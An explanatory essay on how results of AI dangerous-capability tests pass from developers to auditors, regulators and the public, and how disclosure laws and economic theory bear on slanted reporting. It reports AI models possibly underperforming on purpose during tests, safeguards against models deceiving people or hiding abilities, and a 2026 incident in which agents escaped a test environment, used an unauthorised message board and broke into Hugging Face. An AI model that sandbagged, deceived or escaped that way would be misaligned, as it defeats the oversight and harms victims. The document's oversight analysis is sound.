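# Honest reporting of dangerous AI test results when checking them is costly

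## What passes from developer to auditor, regulator and public

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause grave harm, such as mounting a cyberattack or helping to make a weapon. Companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release and use the results to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards or should stay in-house. Few people outside the company see the tests. Everyone else relies on a disclosure chain, the sequence of parties that pass a result along to the public: the developer, perhaps an outside auditor, a regulator, and the press. Each party, or link, receives one report and passes on another, usually shorter. A link may have reasons to slant its report, and the next link can detect this only if it has the money, time, access and expertise to check whether the report is true. Together, these requirements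 are called the verification cost.

### How the tests work

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks the usual procedure into four steps. First, testers list the ways the model could cause harm. Next, they design proxy tasks that safely stand in for the harmful act, such as breaking into a practice network instead of a real one. Then they try to get the model to do these tasks. If it succeeds, this triggers an action, for example holding back the release until the company has dealt with the risk.

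When a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, the result is harder to interpret than when it passes. Developers take failure as a sign that the model lacks the ability, but this follows only if the testers thought of the relevant threats and no model could do real damage while failing the proxy test. It also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. Testers who skip the tools and extra training that a determined attacker would use may get a false negative. Barnett and Thiergart think adequate elicitation may be achievable for risks from human misuse, provided that testers get more access than the public does, including to a version of the model without safety training. They see no current way to justify a claim of adequate elicitation for risks from a model acting on its own, partly because the model might underperform on purpose.

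### One result, six documents

In a fictional case, a developer tests whether its new model can break into a practice computer network. The developer's own policy sets the danger threshold at a 5 per cent success rate. The model succeeds in three of 40 attempts, or 7.5 per cent, which is over the threshold.

The raw logs hold every instruction, every command the model issued, the tools it had and the score for each attempt. They leave out only the tests that nobody ran. To check the figure, an outsider would need to get the logs, the same version of the model, computing power for a rerun and somebody who knows network security, all of which the developer has already paid for. Seeing only some of the logs may not help much. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), developers give the EU's regulator at least five random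 samples from each relevant evaluation. Five transcripts drawn at random from these 40 would include none of the three successes about two times in three. The code partly covers this gap, because developers must also add any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and the regulator can ask for more. But the developer first decides which transcripts are informative.

Company staff then write an internal risk assessment, which replaces the transcripts with a judgement. It might say that three of 40 attempts succeeded and that more probably would with better tools, but that safeguards on the released product should stop most attackers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, produces such reports every three to six months. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists threat models, evidence, mitigations and reviews of past decisions among their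 contents. Directors can check a report against the logs if they have the staff and the patience, and the company pays for the work. Outside review is rarer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an independent party reviews the report if the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and if Anthropic itself deems the report "significantly redacted". In April 2026 Anthropic loosened this somewhat by allowing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from the board, to request an external review and approve the choice of reviewers.

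A developer publishes a system card with a model to report its tests and safeguards, and most outsiders first learn from it that a test took place. The card usually leaves out prompts, test settings and internal disagreements, some of them for good reason, since a full account of a successful attack would help attackers. In the fictional case, the card might describe a model that "completes some intrusion tasks, though not reliably", and no reader could work out the figure of 7.5 per cent from that description. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, whether its conclusions generalise, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings. Independent researchers can pay to test the released product, but they are then testing its safeguards as well as the model, so a failed attempt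 to reproduce the attack proves little about the model itself.

An auditor can examine the evidence behind the card, sometimes before the card is published. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews, in proportion to the audit's scope. Auditors' access now depends on one-off contracts whose terms outsiders seldom see, and the developer can substantially influence the audit's timing, scope and publication. The developer often pays for the audit too, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent. They grade audits on four levels of assurance. Current audits reach the lowest level at best, where auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. An auditor could rule out material deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels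 were not yet feasible in January 2026. In the fictional case, an auditor with a week and no logs might honestly report finding no reason to doubt the company's conclusion. Readers would not learn how little the auditor could see unless the report stated it.

A confidential filing to a regulator can be more or less detailed than the system card, depending on the jurisdiction. Agency staff could check the filing if they had the logs and the funding for people able to read them. New York plans to divide the cost of running the responsible state office among the large developers (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and a lead author of the expert report behind California's law, told CalMatters (2025) that the law's effect would depend heavily on the agencies that enforce it and on their resources.

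The public summary comes last, from an agency, a journalist or both. By then the 40 attempts may have become a sentence about "growing cyber capabilities across the industry" that names no model. A member of the public who doubted it would have to trace it back through every earlier step at their own expense, while everyone else shared the benefit.

### Five ways to mislead

The developer in this case could lie and report no successes in 40 attempts. This is the riskiest choice for the developer, because the logs are evidence against the claim and any employee who has seen them knows it is false. The developer can more safely omit the intrusion test from the system card and describe only the easier tests, in which the model did nothing alarming.

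Weak elicitation occurs earlier, during the testing itself. If testers give the model no tools and a short time limit, it may fail all 40 attempts, and every later document can then be accurate but leave a wrong impression of what the model can do. Weak elicitation is also the hardest of the five to tell from an honest shortage of time or skill. Vague wording reports the result in a form that nobody can use or refute. For example, "limited uplift" could describe a model on either side of the threshold. Delay requires no distortion, because even a full and candid account cannot inform anyone's decision about a release if it appears four months afterward.

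A chain is truthful if it leaves the public believing what the test showed. A series of individually true sentences can fail this standard if together they mislead. The chain can also simplify a great deal. "The model crossed the company's own threshold for cyberattacks" leaves out nearly everything in the logs and is still truthful. A newspaper that reported three successes on a practice network as proof that the model can rob any bank would make the chain untruthful by exaggerating, as a developer would by staying silent. A chain can be truthful even when the test is wrong. Honest testers miss things, and a truthful chain passes on their mistake along with how hard they tried, because "failed in 40 attempts without tools" is a different finding from "cannot do it".

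### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, puts its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and report on each new model. The act defines catastrophic risk by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of this text. The governor signed its final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, but the act is not yet in force. The codified text, the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business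 Law Section 1421*, gives an effective date of 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code of practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. Its safety chapter applies only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models, according to the Commission.

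| | California (SB 53) | EU (AI Act, through the code) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Public receives, with a new model | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement | A summary, where necessary to assess or reduce risk, minus sensitive material | As in California |
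| Regulator receives | Summaries of risk from the developer's internal use of its models, normally every three months | The full Model Report, without redactions unless national security law requires them | As in California, on a schedule that the state office accepts |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |

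The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine writes in *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025) that, broadly, California makes developers disclose to the public and the EU makes them disclose to regulators. That is about right for test results, but a California developer owes the public a report only when it deploys a model, which means making it available to third parties. If the company in the fictional case keeps its model for its own engineers, the three successes belong in a quarterly summary sent through a confidential portal to California's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services. Those summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and only staff with a specific need to know may read them.

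The state's own annual report will not fill the gap either, because it covers only incidents, in anonymised totals. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A dangerous test result is not an incident by itself. The act's definition requires either actual harm or a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The public could therefore remain unaware of a result well over the threshold without anyone breaking the law.

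These laws address some of the five ways of misleading better than others. California and New York both forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines for violations and an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban clearly covers the lie about 40 failures and probably covers a sufficiently misleading omission. It is harder to apply to vague wording. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. They must also keep the full text for five years, which preserves it for a later investigator to check.

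The California and New York laws have no rule on elicitation. The EU code requires developers to describe how they elicited the model's abilities, how they scored the tests and what access they gave to outside evaluators. But it allows more delay. California and New York require publication before or at release, whereas the EU's regulator may let a developer acting in good faith file up to 15 business days late. The developer must send an interim report without delay, but that report need contain only the developer's reasons for going ahead and any material changes in the wider risk landscape. The full test results can follow once the model is on sale.

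Sources disagree about how much these disclosures are checked. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as an arrangement in which companies disclose and government bodies have the power to verify, and it lists New York and Illinois among the states that have copied it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of the act supports ARI's objection, since the state may investigate but is not required to inspect any logs. California's auditor laws of September 2026 do not change that, because they regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire one (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework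 For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that the state published proposals for further legislation on 18 November 2026, including continuing oversight of developers.

### Talk, evidence and a model worth 100

Economists who study disclosure distinguish cheap talk from hard evidence. Cheap talk is a claim that costs nothing to make and that the receiver cannot check. Hard evidence is a record that the sender can withhold but cannot forge, because the receiver can check it.

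A regulator must decide whether to clear a model for release. Before seeing any report, the regulator believes there is a 0.3 probability that the model is over the danger threshold. Only the developer knows the test result. Whatever the test showed, clearance is worth 100 to the developer and refusal is worth nothing. The developer therefore has a bias, meaning a wish that the receiver believe something more or less favourable than the evidence supports. Bias is a motive, and a developer can have it without lying. Others in the reporting chain may be biased too. An auditor hoping for repeat business might favour the developer, and a campaign group might be biased against it.

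Suppose first that the developer can send only cheap talk, a one-line message that the model is under the threshold. If the regulator cleared every model whose developer sent that message, a developer with a dangerous model would gain 100 by sending it too. Honest reporting is then not an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone. Instead, every developer sends the same message, and the regulator learns nothing and still puts the probability of danger at 0.3. If the regulator finds 0.3 too high and refuses everyone, the seven developers in ten whose models are under the threshold each lose 100 because they cannot prove it. The message would remain unreliable even if developers with dangerous models lied only half the time, because the probability that a model reported as under the threshold was dangerous would still be 0.15 out of 0.85, or about 0.18.

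If developers can hand over logs that the regulator can authenticate, only those whose models passed can prove a pass. The logs show what happened in the test, but they don't establish everything the model can do. If weak elicitation let four in ten dangerous models pass, a model with genuine logs of a pass would still have a probability of about 0.15 (0.12/0.82) of being dangerous. The logs are also proof only to a receiver able to check them, so an agency without engineers would have to treat them as an unverified claim.

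When the regulator can check the result, a developer cannot pass off a bad result as a good one, but it can still report nothing.

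## Why withholding a result should count against the developer, and when it does not

Withholding a result can hurt a developer if its audience knows that it had one to report, because the audience takes silence as a sign of bad news. Economists call this argument unravelling, and it concludes that everyone with checkable news ends up disclosing it. The standard versions are in Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

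### Four developers and four scores

Four developers have each tested a model. Their risk scores are 0, 10, 20 and 30, where a higher score means a more dangerous model. Customers and regulators know the four scores but not which developer has which. Every developer wants them to believe that its score is low. It can publish its logs, which anyone can check, or keep quiet.

If all four keep quiet, the audience can only assign each of them the average score, 15. The developer at 0 loses most from this, so it publishes. The remaining scores, 10, 20 and 30, average 20, and the developer at 10 would rather publish than be taken for a 20. The last two scores average 25, so the developer at 20 publishes too. Only the developer at 30 is left, and the audience knows its score whether it publishes or not.

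Grossman gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. A buyer who hears that a box contains "at least six" should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. By the same reasoning, a developer that reports a success rate "below 5 per cent" should expect readers to assume a rate just below 5 per cent. Grossman also showed that the argument works for a monopolist, because customers can force unravelling even without rival sellers. The argument therefore still applies when only one company has a model of a given ability.

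Milgrom proved a more general version. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them, but cannot misreport them. Because he could always reveal everything, whatever he chooses to reveal must leave the buyer with an estimate of quality at least as high as the full data would support. A rational buyer's estimates are also right on average, so if they are never too low, they can never be too high either. The buyer therefore ends up with the same estimate as if the salesman had revealed everything. The buyer reaches this estimate by assuming that the salesman withholds only what is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

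If the audience's scepticism about silence always led developers to disclose, a government would only need to ban false statements, and a duty to disclose would add nothing. But this argument depends on five premises, all of them doubtful for AI tests. The audience must know that a result exists, be able to check it for free, treat silence as a sign of an unfavourable result, and know what the developer wants people to believe. Disclosure must also cost the developer nothing.

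### Doubt about whether a result exists

Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) studied senders who may have nothing to disclose. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) explain that a sender with bad news can pretend to have no news, because nobody can verify that a sender is uninformed.

Suppose that a developer is equally likely to have any of the four scores, and that one developer in five never ran the test. Developers at 0, 10 and 20 still publish. Those at 30 keep quiet, and the audience cannot tell them from the ones that never tested. The two groups are equally large, so the audience's estimate for a silent developer is 22.5, halfway between 30 and the average of 15 expected for untested developers. A developer with the worst score therefore looks considerably safer than it is, while one that never ran the test looks worse than it should. Once more than a third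 of developers have no result, those at 20 also do better by keeping quiet. If half have none, the estimate for a silent developer falls to about 18.

Outsiders often cannot tell why an AI test result is missing. If a system card does not mention a test for help with biological weapons, the company may have skipped the test, started it late or disliked the result. Even a long list of results may leave out bad ones. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, analyses a hedge fund that trades privately before it opens to investors. The manager can hide when the trading record began and show only the recent part. However long a record investors see, the full one might be longer and have a worse start, so some suspicion remains. Similarly, a developer may report every test on the final version of a model but omit the results from earlier versions.

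A developer can also choose not to learn a result. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) models a sender who privately chooses what to find out and then decides what to say. If the sender can prove at least some good news, it reveals everything it has learned, as the unravelling argument predicts, but it still influences the receiver by choosing what not to learn.

A regulator who clears any model with a probability of danger of 0.2 or less can end up clearing many dangerous models if the test is weak. If 60 out of 200 models are dangerous, a regulator with a perfect test would clear only the 140 safe ones. With a weaker test that passes all 140 safe models and 35 of the dangerous ones, the regulator would clear all 175, because the probability that a passing model is dangerous is 35 out of 175, or exactly 0.2. This would happen even if the developers published every result in full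 and the regulator understood the test perfectly.

Escudé finds that the receiver (here, the regulator) does best when the sender (the developer) can prove only conclusive good news, because the sender then has a reason to learn everything. A regulator could imitate this by giving no credit for an inconclusive pass. But hardly any test could meet that standard today, because it is difficult to prove that a test adequately elicited the model's capabilities.

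### Evidence that is expensive to check

Grossman's main result assumes that checking costs nothing, as when someone counts apples or weighs a diamond. Patients cannot verify a doctor's claim that "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", and they might need years of medical training to understand the real evidence. Test logs are more like the doctor's evidence. If the audience cannot check them, all four developers stay at 15 and the unravelling never starts.

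In Escudé's model, a sender that cannot prove anything better than what the receiver already believed may choose not to test at all. There is always an equilibrium in which it learns nothing and passes nothing on, and the sender prefers no other equilibrium to it. A company would still have its own reasons to test, such as avoiding an accident, but impressing the regulator would not be one of them.

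For such cases, Grossman proposes a warranty instead. A buyer cannot easily inspect how well a car was built but can see whether it breaks down, so a seller can promise to pay for breakdowns. Buyers then treat anything less than a full warranty as a sign of poor quality. Warranties work poorly for the most serious AI risks because the failure might be an attack that kills many people. A promise to pay would be of little use by then, even from a company that could afford it.

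Readers also have limited time. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's data points. In equilibrium the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer infers that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. The buyer's inference is correct, but the buyer never learns how bad the others are. Similarly, if a system card presents ten reassuring tests out of 50, even a sceptical reader can't tell how bad the other 40 results are.

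### When disclosure has a cost

Publishing a test result can help attackers, inform competitors or take up the time of staff who are needed elsewhere. Verrecchia (1983) modelled disclosure with a fixed cost. Suppose risk scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 30, and publishing harms a developer as much as a 3-point rise in its perceived score. Developers with scores up to 24 publish. The cut-off is 24 because publishing that score is as bad as being thought a 27, which is the average score of the developers who stay silent. If the harm doubles to 6 points, the cut-off falls to 18.

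In Verrecchia's model, silence is therefore still bad news, but a silent developer is no longer necessarily the worst one. In *Discretionary Disclosure*, Richarson (2001) summarises this work as showing that when the fixed cost of disclosure is higher, a firm needs better news before it will disclose. More precise information has the opposite effect, because withholding it does the firm more harm. The cost may also fall over time, for instance once competitors have caught up. In *Verrecchia (1983)*, Zhu suggests that this could explain why some companies report late. An AI developer's delay might have the same innocent explanation.

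Outsiders rarely know what disclosure would cost a particular company. *Random Disclosure Costs* treats this cost as known only to the company. Its model includes two earlier ones as special cases: Verrecchia's, where the cost is the same for everyone, and Dye's, where it is either zero or infinite. In the general case, a silent company may have bad news, a high cost, or some of each. When costs are generally low, more uncertainty about them makes disclosure less likely. The paper fits the model to companies' earnings forecasts and estimates that costs are high on average and vary widely. This variation can explain why many companies volunteer bad news, which a single fixed cost cannot.

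Unravelling can still happen when disclosure is costly. If very bad outcomes are common enough, the audience's estimate for silent companies becomes so poor that most companies would rather pay to disclose than stay silent. Dangerous AI capabilities might fit this description, if the audience assumes the worst when a company says nothing.

Lowering the cost of disclosure can also fail to increase it, contrary to the usual conclusion. In *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) assume that a company knows its own value but that investors receive its report with some random error. Companies above a certain value disclose. Because of the error, investors cannot fully distinguish the weakest company that discloses from the better ones, so they overprice it, which leads still weaker companies to disclose. If the cost of disclosure is small, every company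 discloses.

At higher costs the model usually has two equilibria. In one, few companies disclose, and raising the cost reduces their number. In the other, nearly all disclose, and observers assume a silent company is among the very worst. If the cost rises in this second equilibrium, disclosing is worthwhile for the weakest discloser only if the penalty for silence also rises. The penalty rises when the silent group shrinks to even worse companies, so a higher cost leads more companies to disclose.

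Bertomeu and colleagues use this to explain why companies buy environmental and social ratings that are widely regarded as expensive and unreliable. A company without a rating looks bad. Expensive AI audits could spread similarly if most leading developers already had them. If few did, the expense would more likely deter developers. The result therefore doesn't justify making disclosure expensive, and a government would first have to know which of the two equilibria it was in. In a sample of US companies from 2004 to 2015, the average yearly frequency of management forecasts was 54 per cent, far from both extremes.

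### Readers who are not sceptical enough

All of these models assume that readers think about why a company might be silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple laboratory game. One player had private information and chose whether to disclose it, and another had to act on whatever the first revealed. The researchers also asked both players what they believed.

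Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average those expectations were correct. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of missing information unless they got repeated feedback. Senders who withheld bad news were therefore acting on a correct judgment that receivers were too trusting.

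A minority of trusting readers is enough to protect the worst developer. In the example with four scores, suppose 30 per cent of the audience assumes that a silent developer has the average score of 15, and everyone else reasons correctly. The developer at 30 then keeps quiet, and the audience's average estimate of its score is 25.5. If 75 per cent are trusting, the developer at 20 also keeps quiet, and the average estimate for the two falls to 17.5, although their true average is 25.

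Unlike players in a laboratory experiment, regulators can hire specialists and may deal with the same company for years. But the finding about feedback is discouraging for AI. Experimenters can tell players after each round what the sender was hiding, while the public seldom finds out what an unpublished test showed, and a dangerous ability may go unused for a long time. People therefore get little practice at interpreting a developer's silence.

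### Not knowing what the developer wants

Readers can assume the worst about a withheld result only if they know what the developer would consider bad news. A company seeking clearance wants its model to look harmless, but when raising money it may want the model to look powerful, and would then be more inclined to hide a weak result than an alarming one.

If half the developers want a low score and half want a high one, and outsiders cannot tell which are which, outsiders learn nothing about a score from a developer's silence. Suppose scores of 0, 10, 20 and 30 are equally likely. Developers who want to look safe publish 0 and 10 and hide 20 and 30, while those who want to look powerful do the reverse, so half of all results stay hidden. The hidden scores average 15, which is what the audience would have guessed before any developer published or stayed silent, so no developer gains by changing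 what it publishes.

An audience may also be unsure whether a sender is choosing what to reveal strategically. Jiang describes a model by Dziuda (2011) in which some senders always reveal everything and others imitate them by including a little unfavourable evidence. Some unfavourable results in a system card are therefore weak evidence of candour, because a company hiding worse results also has a reason to include some bad news.

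### Making the existence of a record public

The audience's knowledge that a result exists is probably the easiest of the five premises to repair. Milgrom noted that his conclusion requires a buyer who can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested relaxing this requirement by making the number of data points random and unverifiable, but he did not pursue the idea. A public list of tests does the opposite by fixing the number in advance.

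*Reputation and Disclosure in Dynamic Networks* (Buhai, 2025) models such an arrangement. A record is sealed, but the public knows that it exists, when it was made, who holds it and when the holder must review it. At each review, the holder releases the record, passes it on or keeps it. If the holder keeps it, the public can rule out any contents that would have led the holder to release it or pass it on.

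Suppose a sealed file contains a score of 0, 10, 20 or 30, and everyone expects the holder to release a 0 or a 10 at the first review. If the holder keeps the file, the score must be 20 or 30. If the holder would release a 20 at the second review but again keeps the file, the score must be 30. Without public review dates, outsiders could not tell whether the holder had decided to keep the file or had not looked at it yet. If they did not know who held the file, they could not tell whose decision it was. Buhai shows that the public would then have to average over these possibilities and would learn much less from a delay.

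Under further conditions, the holder always releases the record eventually. Reviews must continue, each decision to withhold the record must damage the holder's reputation, and the benefit of withholding it must shrink as the record ages. If that benefit starts at 8 and halves every month, and the loss of reputation is 2 per review, the holder gains nothing from further delay after two months. If the loss were 4, the holder would reach that point after one month.

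But the benefit shrinks with delay because old information influences people's decisions less, which makes the guarantee less valuable for AI. By the time the developer discloses the result, the model may have been on sale for months, or a newer one may have replaced it. The reputational loss therefore has to be large enough to force disclosure while the result still matters. Buhai's main model also has only one record, and nothing replaces that record while it is sealed. AI developers constantly change their models and rerun tests, so a public list would need to keep each old entry open until the developer had accounted for it.

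### Registering AI tests in advance

Medical researchers already register clinical trials before they begin, and AI developers could do the same with dangerous-capability evaluations. Before a test, the developer would file the model version, the threat, the number of attempts, the tools and time allowed, the scoring method and the danger threshold. The developer would also name who will hold the logs and when that party must publish the result or explain why not. Sensitive details could stay sealed, so long as the public could see that the entry existed and whether the result or explanation was overdue.

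In the fictional case of the model that broke into a practice network in three of 40 attempts, the developer could no longer leave the test out of its system card unnoticed. A result of "no successes in 20 attempts" would also look odd beside an entry for 40 attempts. If the developer planned to give the model no tools, a specialist could object before the test, while the developer could still change it.

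A voluntary register would be easy to get around. A developer could run the test privately first, then register a "new" test only if it expected to pass. It could also register very little, since an entry that is never completed looks worse than no entry. Regulators could prevent this second tactic by requiring an entry for every major threat and every model above a certain size, so that a missing test would be as visible as a missing result. To detect tests run privately before registration, they would need independent evidence of what the developer had run, such as computing records or statements from staff.

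Registration would not prevent deliberate ignorance either. The weak test that got 175 models cleared would still get them cleared if its design were public, so someone other than the developer has to set or approve a minimum standard of elicitation. Registration also would not make the logs easier to check. It could make disclosure slightly more harmful to the developer by revealing to competitors that a new model exists, although delaying publication of the entries would reduce that harm.

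A register that showed which results companies had held back, and later what those results were, could give readers the feedback that made a difference in the experiment by Jin and colleagues. Regulators and journalists could then learn from past cases how suspicious to be of the next overdue entry.

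## What AI developers have published, left out and reported late

Reviewers who compare developers' reports can see which kinds of result are usually missing, even if they never see the logs. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) compared reports from leading developers to check whether the developers had tested their models both before and after adding safeguards.

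A test of a finished product also tests its safeguards, so the result can be far from that of testing the model alone. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 40 per cent of attempts, and the finished product refuses 95 per cent of requests for it. A test of the product would measure a success rate of 2 per cent. That is accurate for customers, but a thief who copied the model and removed its safeguards would have a model that succeeds 40 per cent of the time. OpenAI measured such a gap after some of its models broke out of a hacking test in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models' tendency to attack infrastructure during such tests could fall more than a hundredfold once they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

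The 2025 review found that companies rarely tested models both with and without safeguards. For Gemini 1.5, Google gave dangerous-capability results only for the model with safeguards, and said refusals had become more frequent but gave no rate. Anthropic reported whether its Claude 3 and 3.5 models had crossed certain thresholds, but gave no results with safeguards in place. OpenAI's system card for o1 was more complete. DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no details of either kind of test for the models reviewed.

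Google left information out, while Anthropic's reporting is closer to vague wording, since a reader who learns only that a model stayed under a threshold cannot tell by how much. These models came out before California required large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, so the review is better evidence of what companies omit when no law requires disclosure than of what they omit now.

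*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, and lists habits it is meant to correct. Some developers say that a model scored "above human average" without stating how expert the humans were. On general benchmarks, companies have sometimes tested several variants of a model to get a better score, or compared their model with a competitor's outdated results. A company could similarly run a safety test on several variants and report only the one that looked least dangerous. The standard builds on earlier proposals that developers publish their prompting and fine-tuning methods, the computing resources available to testers, and any independent review. If developers adopted a common list, readers could at least see which items were missing.

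Other reviewers grade safety frameworks, the policies in which companies say in advance how they will assess risks, where their danger thresholds lie and when they would pause. Twelve companies had published one by the time of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the frameworks against fixed criteria. A company could score well and still publish an evasive system card, so checking whether it did what it promised requires reading the two documents together. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has done this with OpenAI's.

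### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as "high" risk for cyberattacks under its Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework calls for extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. California's SB 53 had made such commitments legally binding a month before the release.

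OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted the claim about autonomy, because an older and weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

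OpenAI seems to have used different standards of proof for cyberattacks and autonomy. It wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "high" level for cyberattacks, but would treat it as high because it could not rule this out. OpenAI also lacked a definitive measure of autonomy, but it relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts to conclude that the model fell short. If it had applied the same caution to autonomy, it would probably have had to add the safeguards.

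The rating and OpenAI's interpretation of its framework are documented. The company is alleged to have broken the law, but the Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. Of the five ways to mislead, vague wording fits this case best, although the promise was vague rather than the test result. A company that can decide what its threshold means after seeing the result will seldom conclude that it crossed the threshold. The proxy tests may also have understated the model's autonomy, which would be weak elicitation, but the dispute produced no direct evidence of this.

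### The missing risk levels

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code. It sets risk tiers in four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The Midas Project says OpenAI has not published these tiers for any major model since. Its complaint covers the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article that relays reporting by the US magazine Fortune.

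OpenAI denies breaking the law. It says that it assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework, which remains the basis of its approach, and that the newer document explains how this approach meets legal requirements. Before the complaint, when it published the newer document in May, OpenAI (2026) had already written that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The company also gave readers a clear rating for cyberattacks, placing GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the highest level.

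The complaint is stronger on loss of control. The Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework has no separate rating for it, so readers cannot find the missing tier there. OpenAI's documents for Astra discuss human control and describe a system that monitors for misbehaviour in real time. But without the tier, nobody outside the company can tell whether these are the measures OpenAI promised for a model at that tier.

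Anyone can easily check this complaint because the system cards are public. If the cards omit the tiers, then, as with a missing test result, readers can't tell whether OpenAI assigned them and kept them private or never assigned them. OpenAI could have prevented this doubt by adding one line to each card.

### What OpenAI disclosed about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, several AI models escaped a closed test environment while OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see the most they could do, so weak elicitation was not the problem. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August account.

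| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent, a model working through a task on its own, use an unauthorised message board, and sees agents reach the internet | That team |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and later resumes testing | Security leaders, who are unaware of the message board |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion that week |
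| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice | The public, but not whose agents they were |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its own agents to the attack | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full technical report | The public |

Hugging Face, the victim, therefore informed the public first. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it said an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack. According to The Record, the company did not know who was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

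OpenAI came forward quickly, a day after it made the connection, but the longer delay was inside the company. About eight weeks passed between the first warning signs and the public statement, and for much of that time the people running the security response did not know what their colleagues had seen. OpenAI has since said that some of the early signs should have triggered an earlier response. At a large developer, a report has to pass between teams and can stall on the way without anyone deciding to hide it.

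The episode is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would disclose an attack that only it knew about. Hugging Face had its own evidence and had already gone to the authorities, so staying silent would have been dangerous for OpenAI.

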